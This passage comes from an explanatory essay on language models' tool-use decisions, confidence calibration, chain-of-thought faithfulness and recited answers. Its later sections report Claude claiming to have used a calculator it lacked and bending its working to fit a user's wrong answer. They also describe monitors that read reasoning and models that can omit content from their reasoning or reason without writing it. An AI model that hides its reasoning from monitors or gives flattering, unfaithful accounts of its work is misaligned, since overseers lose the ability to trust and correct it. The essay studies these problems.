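TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions need a tool. A probe that finds 120 of them and wrongly flags 80 others has an MCC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 84%. A probe that always predicted "no" would have an accuracy of 80% but an MCC of 0.

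In most of the models, probes at many layers and positions could detect whether an arithmetic question needed a tool. This was harder to detect for factual questions. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, probes for this need reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.4 at 86% of the places tested for arithmetic and 40% for facts. Probes for whether the model would call a tool reached that level at 99% of places for arithmetic and 90% for facts.

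The researchers then treated the first probe's output at the last token and layer as the model's internal judgment. In both models they traced this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest group of errors were questions where the probe correctly indicated whether a tool was needed but the model did the opposite. For many of these errors, the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1. Cheng and colleagues call this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap".

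In their most useful test, they took questions not used in training, forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted a need for one, and blocked it otherwise. The remaining mismatches between when a tool was needed and when it was called are therefore the probe's errors.

| Model and questions | Mismatch with model's choice | Mismatch with probe's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
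| Qwen3-8B, facts | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The hidden states clearly contain information that would improve the choice, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only about 14% of the arithmetic problems, so the probe's 9.4% is a modest gain over never calling it. For Llama 3.1 8B, which needed it for about 41%, the probe did much better than either the model or a fixed policy.

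It is less certain that the model internally judges whether it needs a tool, because the probe may be detecting only the length of the numbers, and the model may not use that information. Cheng and colleagues reversed between 94.5% and 100% of the mistaken choices in arithmetic by pushing hidden states in the direction that predicts a call, so that direction affects behaviour. They could not run a comparable test for the direction that predicts need, because no output directly reveals a model's internal judgment.

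Cheng and colleagues also found that the probe directions for need and action are almost at right angles in the late layers, at the last token before the model's reply. In the 70B model, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for facts. They think this is why the signal does not lead to the right action. But the table of calls already shows that need and action are only loosely related, and probes for loosely related properties tend to point in unrelated directions.

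Asking the models worked worse than probing them. When they first had to say "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary, their answers on arithmetic correlated weakly with actual need (MCC 0.07 to 0.23). The question also changed whether they then used a tool. Qwen3-8B reversed its choice on 49% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama 3.1 8B said "no" for every factual question and then never searched. A feeling-of-knowing score obtained this way may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model behaves when it isn't asked.

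Agents show a similar gap later in a task. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop searching after judging the evidence useless, and that those that continue make 2.5 to 2.6 more calls on average.

### Fewer calls in When2Tool

Sun and colleagues built When2Tool to test how models choose between answering directly and calling a tool. It has 18 types of task, each with three levels of difficulty, covering calculation, factual knowledge and procedures with many steps, such as tracing a computer program. The hard factual questions are about invented places and events, so models need the tool to answer them. Without tools, six models solved 69% of the easy tasks on average, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

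With tools available and no instructions about when to use them, most of the models called them too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues tried telling the models to use tools only if necessary, telling them that tools were expensive, or asking them to reason first about whether they needed one. Finally, they used a probe to predict whether a tool was needed. If it predicted no need, they began the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and otherwise with "I need to use a tool for this question". The model then continued the reply but didn't have to do what the opening said.

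The table gives average changes across the six models on tasks that do not require a chain of calls.

| Method | Accuracy, in points | Calls per task | Points lost per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 | 16.8 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −8.4 | −0.46 | 18.4 |
| "Expensive", with reasoning first | −19.7 | −1.00 | 19.6 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −1.7 | −0.48 | 3.6 |

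The probe cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile if a call costs more than about 3.6% of the value of a right answer. If a call costs 10% of that value, and a right answer is worth 1, each task gains 0.048 from saved calls and loses 0.017 from wrong answers. Telling the model that tools are expensive would save almost as many calls but lose 0.084 from wrong answers, because it also discourages calls that the model needs.

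The models varied widely around this average. At the same setting, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. The opening sentence rarely changed what the larger Llama did, and the model's accuracy hardly changed as the probe's threshold moved. Reasoning first sharply lowered both Llama models' accuracy because they wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a correctly formatted request. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

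The main comparison used a probe threshold of 0.5, so the model answered directly when the probe put its chance of succeeding without the tool above 50%. In the earlier example, a model should call the tool as soon as its chance of failing exceeds 15%. A developer could apply that rule by setting the probe's threshold to 0.15, but only if the probe's probabilities are calibrated, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

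Ordinary training was less effective than the probe. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly when it could and called a tool when it had to. After training, the model still made about one tool call per task, slightly more than before.

Agents that work with images also make unnecessary tool calls. *ToolGate* (2026) forced such agents to choose an answer immediately before and after each call. The answer stayed the same in 78.3% of cases. Some of those calls may still have helped, by confirming a correct answer or preparing for a later step.

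### Obvious and subtle needs

Sun and colleagues' probes predicted the need for a tool with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, while Cheng and colleagues found the signal weak for factual questions. The two studies used different questions, labels and measurements, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

In many When2Tool questions, the wording makes it clear whether a tool is needed. A question about an invented kingdom looks different from one about the capital of France, and a trillion-scale product is longer than 20 + 20. TruthfulQA questions give few such clues, and a model that has learned a common falsehood may show no sign of uncertainty about it. Sun and colleagues also trained probes on six sets of ordinary search questions, and these probes reached AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.84.

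They also labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed a single attempt, whereas Cheng and colleagues labelled it necessary unless the model succeeded on all ten attempts. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the first method labels a tool as necessary 10% of the time and the second does so 65% of the time. The second method therefore often gives the same label to questions the model nearly always answers correctly and questions it never does, which makes the boundary harder to predict.

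The probes also differed. Sun and colleagues combined the hidden states of all layers, which worked better than any single layer they tried. The numbers are also not comparable, because AUROC measures only how well a score ranks questions, while MCC depends on the choices made at a particular cutoff.

Sun and colleagues' probe may partly respond to how hard the question looks. They trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own results. At similar numbers of tool calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the one trained on what the model could do. Labels based on the individual model therefore help, but general difficulty accounts for much of the performance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such surface cues.

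*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, found that the model called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. In one case, it searched Wikipedia for "hi". A single direction in the model's hidden states almost perfectly separated prompts that needed a tool from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.998. But when the developers used that direction to steer the model, alongside their hand-written rules for tool use, usable replies rose only from 91 to 93 out of 159, and they left the steering out of the released system.

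Cheng and Sun both assume in their labels that a tool will help wherever the model fails alone. That is reasonable for a calculator but less so for a search engine. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-4B normally made 802 searches and answered 26.0% of questions correctly. With the probe, it made 404 searches and answered 28.8% correctly. Many of the original searches must have contributed little, even on questions the model could not answer alone. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) avoids the assumption with a third kind of label, training its detectors on errors that models make in ordinary use, such as unnecessary calls.

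### People who look up what they remember

People also look up answers they could have remembered. Psychologists study this with a table of word pairs at the top of a screen. A pair appears in the centre, and the participant says whether the table contains it. At first everyone has to search the table. The pairs stay the same from trial to trial, though their positions change, so participants can gradually start answering from memory, which is faster.

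Older adults make this change later than younger ones, and some never do. In a 2000 experiment by Wendy Rogers and colleagues, 37% of the older participants were still searching the table after long practice, while almost all of the younger ones had stopped.

Hertzog and Touron (2011), in *Age differences in memory retrieval shift*, tested whether older adults rely less on memory because they have a weaker feeling of knowing. They compared adults aged 18 to 24 with adults aged 61 to 81. Some participants saw a pair without the table and quickly rated their confidence that they knew it as high or low. Others quickly chose between seeing the table and answering from memory. The ratings differed only slightly between the age groups, but older adults chose memory much less often. Hertzog and Touron conclude that older adults learn the pairs more slowly at first and later remain reluctant to rely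 on what they have learned.

This resembles the gap in language models, where a model may call a tool even when a signal indicates that it can answer alone. The human evidence is less direct in one way, because one group of people gave the ratings and another made the choices. But it is stronger in another, because people made the ratings themselves, whereas a probe's output is a researcher's reading of the model.

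The threshold rule suggests some of this caution could be reasonable. Searching the table is almost always accurate and takes only a little time, so someone who cares much more about accuracy than speed should keep searching until their memory is nearly perfect. But Hertzog and Touron also describe a 2007 experiment in which payments for faster responses made older adults rely on memory sooner, without making more errors. Many of them must therefore have been looking up pairs they already knew well enough.

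Similar-looking items have a comparable effect on people of any age. In 1994, Phillip Ackerman and Dan Woltz found that a third of their participants kept using the table when all the first words came from one category and all the second words from another, compared with 3% when the words came from different categories. Confusable pairs are harder to remember, so a lower chance of being right could justify more searching. However, when another group studied the confusable pairs and took occasional memory tests, the share who kept using the table fell to 20%. The tests may have made some people aware of what they knew, or helped them learn it.

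Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert use the term "cognitive offloading" for physical actions that reduce mental work, such as writing a note. In a 2016 review, they argued that people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and that these judgments can be wrong. Annika Boldt and Gilbert tested the role of confidence in 2019 with a task that required people to remember to do things later. They told one group how to set reminders and left the other to think of it. In both groups, people set more reminders when they were less confident in their memory, regardless of how good it was.

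Better calibration would help people who set needless reminders because they underrate their memory. On its own, it would do less for the older adults in Hertzog and Touron's experiment, whose feeling of knowing was already close to that of younger people.

### Confidence before and after the call

A model with a tool needs two kinds of confidence. Before the call it needs to estimate whether the tool is necessary, and afterwards it needs to estimate whether its answer is right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define good calibration separately for each:

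*P*(call warranted | *C*_call = *c*) = *c*

*P*(answer right | *C*_answer = *c*) = *c*

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, if the model is 80% confident that it needs a tool, it should need one 80% of the time.

A model's confidence that it needs to search can differ widely from its confidence in its answer to the same question. A model might correctly be 99% confident that it has to search for the schoolteacher's birth year, find a page about someone with the same name, and have only a 50% chance of being right. It should then be less confident in its answer, but no less confident that it needed to search. Lin and colleagues add that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Misjudging the need to search wastes a call or brings in misleading material, while misplaced confidence in the answer gives the user a false answer. They therefore recommend calibrating the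 two kinds of confidence separately and setting a threshold for each.

Calibration after a tool call also has to account for which questions lead to a call. If a model answers the easy questions directly, only the hard ones reach the search engine, and accuracy measured on all questions will overstate accuracy on the hard ones. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Jia and others that accounts for this by jointly setting the thresholds for answering directly and for trusting a search.

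The kind of tool makes a difference too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

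| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives clear signs of failure, such as error messages, while a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. They did not test this explanation directly, and the factual and mathematical questions differed in more than the tool. Even with code, the model's confidence was still 87% or more on answers that were all wrong.

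The same experiment shows that access to a tool can lower accuracy. On MATH-500, the model solved 63.4% of the problems without code, 48.6% when told to use code and 77.0% after training. In the threshold rule, *q* was below *p* until the model learned to use the tool, so calling it would not have been worthwhile even with no penalty for calls.

Xuan and colleagues then trained models to report their confidence more accurately. A simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the reported confidence *C* and the result, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Right and wrong answers both score 0 when the reported confidence is zero, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on NQ was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training.

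Their alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart:

reward if right = 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *C*)²]

reward if wrong = −β₂*C*²

If both constants are 1, a right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. At any confidence level, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. This version raised accuracy on NQ to 45.5% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 53 to 30 percentage points. That gap is still too large for a model to rely on its confidence when deciding whether to search again. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

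### When to trust the result

A model can get a question wrong even when its tool returns the right answer. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give the example of finding the smallest distance *a* from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The squared distance is *x*² + (½*x*² − 9)², which is smallest when *x*² = 16, so *a*² is 17. The model's code returned 17, but its written reasoning had reached 18, and the model answered 18.

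Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by models that combine reasoning with code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the result of the code, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its reasoning. Ignoring a correct result from the code accounted for at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

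Always accepting the result would not solve the problem, because the code may calculate the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues therefore use the model's confidence in the code it wrote. For each token of the code they take the highest probability that the model gave to any token, and they combine these values as a geometric mean:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A single uncertain token lowers this more than it would lower an ordinary average. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. If *C* reaches a set threshold, the model receives an inserted instruction to accept the result. Otherwise, it receives one to reconsider both its reasoning and its code.

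This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, but the gains were uneven. For SimpleTIR-7B, about two-thirds of the improvement came from one of the five test sets, Minerva Math, where accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7%.

The method suits tools whose output follows exactly from the input, because the main risk is that the model will specify the wrong calculation. With a search engine, a well-written query can still return a false or irrelevant page. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which models accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their stored knowledge, and others in which the order of conflicting documents changed the answer. Confidence in the query would not reveal either problem, so the model also has to assess the source and compare it with other evidence.

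## Whether the written working shows how the answer was reached

Someone who works out 47 × 86 can report the intermediate results, 3,760 and 282, but someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 has no steps to report. They can explain that seven eights add up to 56, but that justifies the answer without describing how they reached it.

A language model can do the same at greater length. It could recall 4,042 and then write out a calculation that leads to that number. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, so this calculation would be correct but unfaithful.

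### Asking people how they solved a problem

Psychologists have long distrusted what people report about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) trace this distrust to behaviourism, which studied observable behaviour and rejected introspection. They defend verbal reports by arguing that people can describe the information they are attending to at the time. This defence works much better for 3,760 and 282 than for the moment when 56 comes to mind.

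Research on arithmetic relied on such reports anyway, including Siegler's studies of how children add. The children's answer times supported their reports, though some who had just discovered the min strategy did not report using it.

In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft gave adults simple arithmetic problems with instructions that favoured either remembering or calculating. The instructions changed both the strategies people reported and their performance. The change in performance suggests that some people really did switch strategies, rather than just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Either way, the reports did not show what people would have done without the instructions.

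The form of the question can also affect which strategies people use. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a study of 99 fourteen-year-olds in which the 58 who explained their answers in writing used a different mix of strategies from the 41 who explained them aloud.

Other studies support people's reports of their methods. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplication problems and asked half of them to describe their methods. Describing their methods made the least fluent participants slower and more accurate, but did not change the others' performance. *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* found that the reports of 106 children largely fit known patterns of speed and accuracy. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty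 effects*, people's reports of their strategies predicted their performance better than any other measure in the study, although these participants were better at arithmetic than most.

Catherine Thevenot and colleagues proposed a more objective test in 2007. A person adds two numbers and then judges whether a given number was one of the two. Someone who splits 28 + 13 into 28 + 10 + 3 has to handle several extra numbers, which should make 28 and 13 harder to recognize. Recognition took 1,180 milliseconds after small sums and 1,562 after large ones. When people compared the numbers instead of adding them, recognition time rose only from 1,127 to 1,185 milliseconds.

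Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, found two problems with this test. People were 390 milliseconds slower to recognize the original numbers after large sums than after large comparisons, but they were also 162 milliseconds slower to judge whether a number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the original numbers. About 40% of the recognition delay may therefore come from switching away from a hard task. The test also failed to distinguish simple addition from simple multiplication, although people report calculating more often when they add.

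Metcalfe concludes that the test can't replace self-reports. But the second argument is partly circular, because much of the evidence that people calculate more when adding comes from self-reports.

### How Claude explained 36 + 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59, it described carrying the 1, although it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a memorized last digit. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Training shaped the internal paths that add numbers without anyone specifying a method, while the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, who usually describe the schoolbook method.

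The model would probably have given the same explanation if it had recalled the whole answer. It also wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, the reasoning can help to produce the answer, but it may not.

### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in which the same model wrote out its steps before answering. In each one, the model had to multiply a number by five and round the result down to a whole number.

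In the first case, the number was the square root of 0.64. The model wrote 0.8, and its internal activity showed that it got this by taking the square root of 64, so the written step faithfully reflected how it reached the answer.

In the second, the number was the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and think it guessed, though they can't rule out a rough calculation that their method failed to detect.

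The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. Internally, it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.

The researchers also varied the user's answer. A model that calculated the cosine should write the same value every time, whereas one that worked backwards from an answer of 3, for example, would need a value of at least 0.6 but below 0.8. The written steps changed to fit the user's answer, which supports the tracing result. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, so anyone can run it.

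These three examples come from one model released in 2024, so they show that both faithful and unfaithful steps occur, but not how often. Readers can't easily tell the two kinds of step apart from the text alone, since "0.8" appears as a plausible intermediate result in both the first and third examples.

### Right answers from broken derivations

Sometimes the steps are visibly wrong and the answer is still right. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions in Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then produced the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it. It checked only the case *n* = 1 before giving this pair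 as the solution for every *n*.

Mang and colleagues call a jump of this kind a Miracle Step. In solutions with correct answers, their annotators classed 21 of the 131 flaws they counted as Miracle Steps. Other flaws suggest luck more than hidden knowledge. For example, someone can "simplify" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and still get the right answer, 1/4.

To test whether the model could reach the answers without reasoning, the researchers had it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test set. They included it for 83% of the problems where the model's working had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those where the working had other flaws.

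Chance can't explain the result, even with 64 candidates allowed. Answers in one of the test sets, AIME 2024, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 different random numbers from that range would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

Mang and colleagues conclude that the model had probably memorized some of the answers during its first stage of training, although they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. They also consider several other explanations. The problems were probably not too easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt even with reasoning. Guessing should have worked much less often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, but the success rates were similar.

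One of the paper's examples suggests a different explanation. An AIME problem about a game with up to 2,024 tokens asks how many starting numbers let the second player win. The correct answer was 809, and the candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518. These five are, to within 1, a half, a third, two-thirds, a quarter and three-quarters of 2,024, and 809 is just under two-fifths. Memorizing 809 would not explain why the other candidates are also close to simple fractions of 2,024. It seems more likely that the model recognized the kind of answer the problem would have and then guessed the fraction.

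Either route lets the model reach an answer that its written steps do not support. Training that rewards only the final answer reinforces this shortcut as much as it would a sound derivation.

Stronger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but its reasoning was flawed in 4 of those answers. The reasoning was flawed in 8 of 27 correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

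The researchers then trained another copy of the small model with a reward for its steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. The table compares the number of flaws in the two trained models' correct solutions.

| Flaw | Reward for the answer | Reward for the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored conditions, such as not checking for division by zero | 232 | 113 |
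| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps dropped by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged these solutions, but a comparison with human judgments found no sign that it favoured the newly trained model.

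Sound steps are good evidence that a model can solve the problem, but the model may have reached the answer another way before writing them. This may not matter much in mathematics, because a valid derivation proves the answer however the model reached it. It matters more when a model explains a decision, because a reasonable justification doesn't show that the model decided for that reason.

### When the reasoning has to be written

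A model's layers can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass, so a long enough calculation has to continue through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as an opportunity for safety, because if a hard task forces a model to use its written reasoning as working memory, a person or another program can read part of the process.

This suggests that written reasoning is the best evidence of how a model reached an answer when the model could not have reached that answer without it. That rule holds for Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which is weak evidence because Claude had already answered.

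The cosine example with the user's answer is a harder test of the rule. Claude could not calculate the cosine of 23,423 in a single pass, but the user had already given it the final answer. Before using the rule to trust written steps, researchers have to know that the question is hard and also exclude other routes to the answer, such as a hint, a memory or a good guess.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning is a useful start but can mislead, because a model may need the extra forward passes that come with writing but not the content of what it writes. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in their experiment with "Let me think."

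A better comparison uses filler of the same length. If a model is right with probability *r* after its own reasoning and *f* after filler, the share of its right answers that depend on the content is at least

(*r* − *f*) / *r*

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of long multiplications with its own reasoning and 9% with filler. At least 90% of the right answers it gave with reasoning then depended on what it wrote. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 27.9% with reasoning and 26.2% with filler, so the minimum is only about 6%. The true share could be higher, because reasoning may help on some questions and hurt on others. But the written reasoning on these factual questions is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answers than the multiplication working would be.

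Even when the content of the working affects the answer, some lines may have no effect. Researchers can test a line by changing it, as Merin did with the written value of *b*, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### What unfaithful reasoning can reveal

Written reasoning can be highly informative even when it leaves something out, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025. Earlier that year, Anthropic had reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The hints in experiments like Anthropic's were often simple enough to use without any written steps. When METR gave models clues that took several steps to solve, their reasoning almost always showed them working the clues out.

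This strongly supports the rule, because the models had the same reason to use a clue in both cases, and the main difference was whether they needed to write to use it. The cosine example also fits METR's broader point. Claude did not mention that it had started from the user's answer, but a careful reader should be suspicious of a cosine of exactly 0.8 given without working.

Other evidence comes from attempts to catch misbehaviour with a monitor, usually a second language model that checks the first one's actions, reasoning or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Longer reasoning may contain more of the steps the model needed, but it also gives a monitor more chances to notice something.

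### Harder problems without written steps

The rule covers fewer questions as models become able to do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, even without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

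The same written solution to a 20-minute problem may therefore be good evidence of how an earlier model reached the answer but poor evidence of how GPT-6 Astra did. Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, like whether it needs a tool, depends on the model as well as the question.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but they struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This ability matters even on problems that a model can't solve without writing, because the model might write the steps it needs and omit its reason for taking them. Since the models were explicitly told to omit content, the test doesn't show how often they would do so without being told.

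AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these trends as a problem for oversight. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what drives the change. One factor is how well the base model predicts text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

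perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing.

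This is awkward for developers because the first stage of training aims for better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and urges all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their own models. A correlation doesn't show that perplexity itself is the cause, since developers often improve several things at once. Either way, developers need to watch the trend to know whether written reasoning will remain useful.

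OpenAI found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before producing each token. Each extra loop allows more steps in sequence, so the model needs to write fewer of them down.

Later training seems to affect a different ability, which is controlling what the model's reasoning contains. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve this control. It treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

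Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

*I* = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* is uncertainty in bits. If four outputs are equally likely before the reasoning, *H* is 2 bits. If the reasoning narrows them to two equally likely outputs, *H* falls to 1 bit, so the reasoning has provided 1 bit of information.

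The researchers tested this training method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, for example by training them to shorten it. Monitoring improved in all three. In models that had not been altered in this way, the method also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

Written working can show what a model's answer will be even if the model didn't need the working to reach it. If a model recalls 4,042 and writes it in the first line, a reader knows what the final answer will be but not how the model got it.

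## Detecting recited answers

Recitation means recalling a memorized answer when the question called for working it out. It is often impossible to tell from a single reply whether a model recalled its answer, so most tests compare its answers across carefully chosen questions. Outsiders can run these tests because they don't require access to the model's hidden states.

### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. They recall the answer to the usual question and don't notice that this one is different.

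*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives another example, a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat. Snoopy is a dog, but many people overlook the mistake because cats and dogs are similar. They are more likely to notice if the question calls Snoopy a mouse. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit explained such errors by partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they have stored in memory and accept a match that is close enough. Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, and the rest of the question fits, so "two" comes to mind.

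Early language models made the same mistakes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 fell for such questions 72% of the time. One example was "Who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid?", although the church is in Barcelona. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question itself.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) found that these errors had disappeared in GPT-4. But the question about how many animals Moses took on the ark is famous, so a model may have memorized the reply that it was Noah. New questions are a better test. For example, the study also asked where on their bodies whales have their gills, although whales have no gills.

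### Changing a problem so that the old answer is wrong

The same idea works for problems that require reasoning. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars that leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. A model that still answers 2.3 hours has probably recited the usual solution.

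Yan and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on 158 pairs of original and altered problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% of the original problems and 23% of the altered ones, and OpenAI's o1 solved 86% and 30%. The average drop across all models was 52 percentage points. Longer reasoning made little difference to results on the altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 27% of them without extended reasoning and 25% with it.

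A model might also assume that the user made a typing error and answer the question they probably meant. Yan and colleagues therefore told the models that the problems were correct and that they should take them literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41%, but the average gap was still 47 points. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

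A model can detect a change to a familiar problem and still answer the original. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. This differs from the Moses illusion, in which people don't notice the change. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model missed the change or rejected it, but its written reasoning may.

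Newer models still fail many tests of this kind. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Without extended reasoning, nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles.

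To check whether the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest word for word. The table shows how often five of the models completed a riddle almost exactly, and how often they solved each version.

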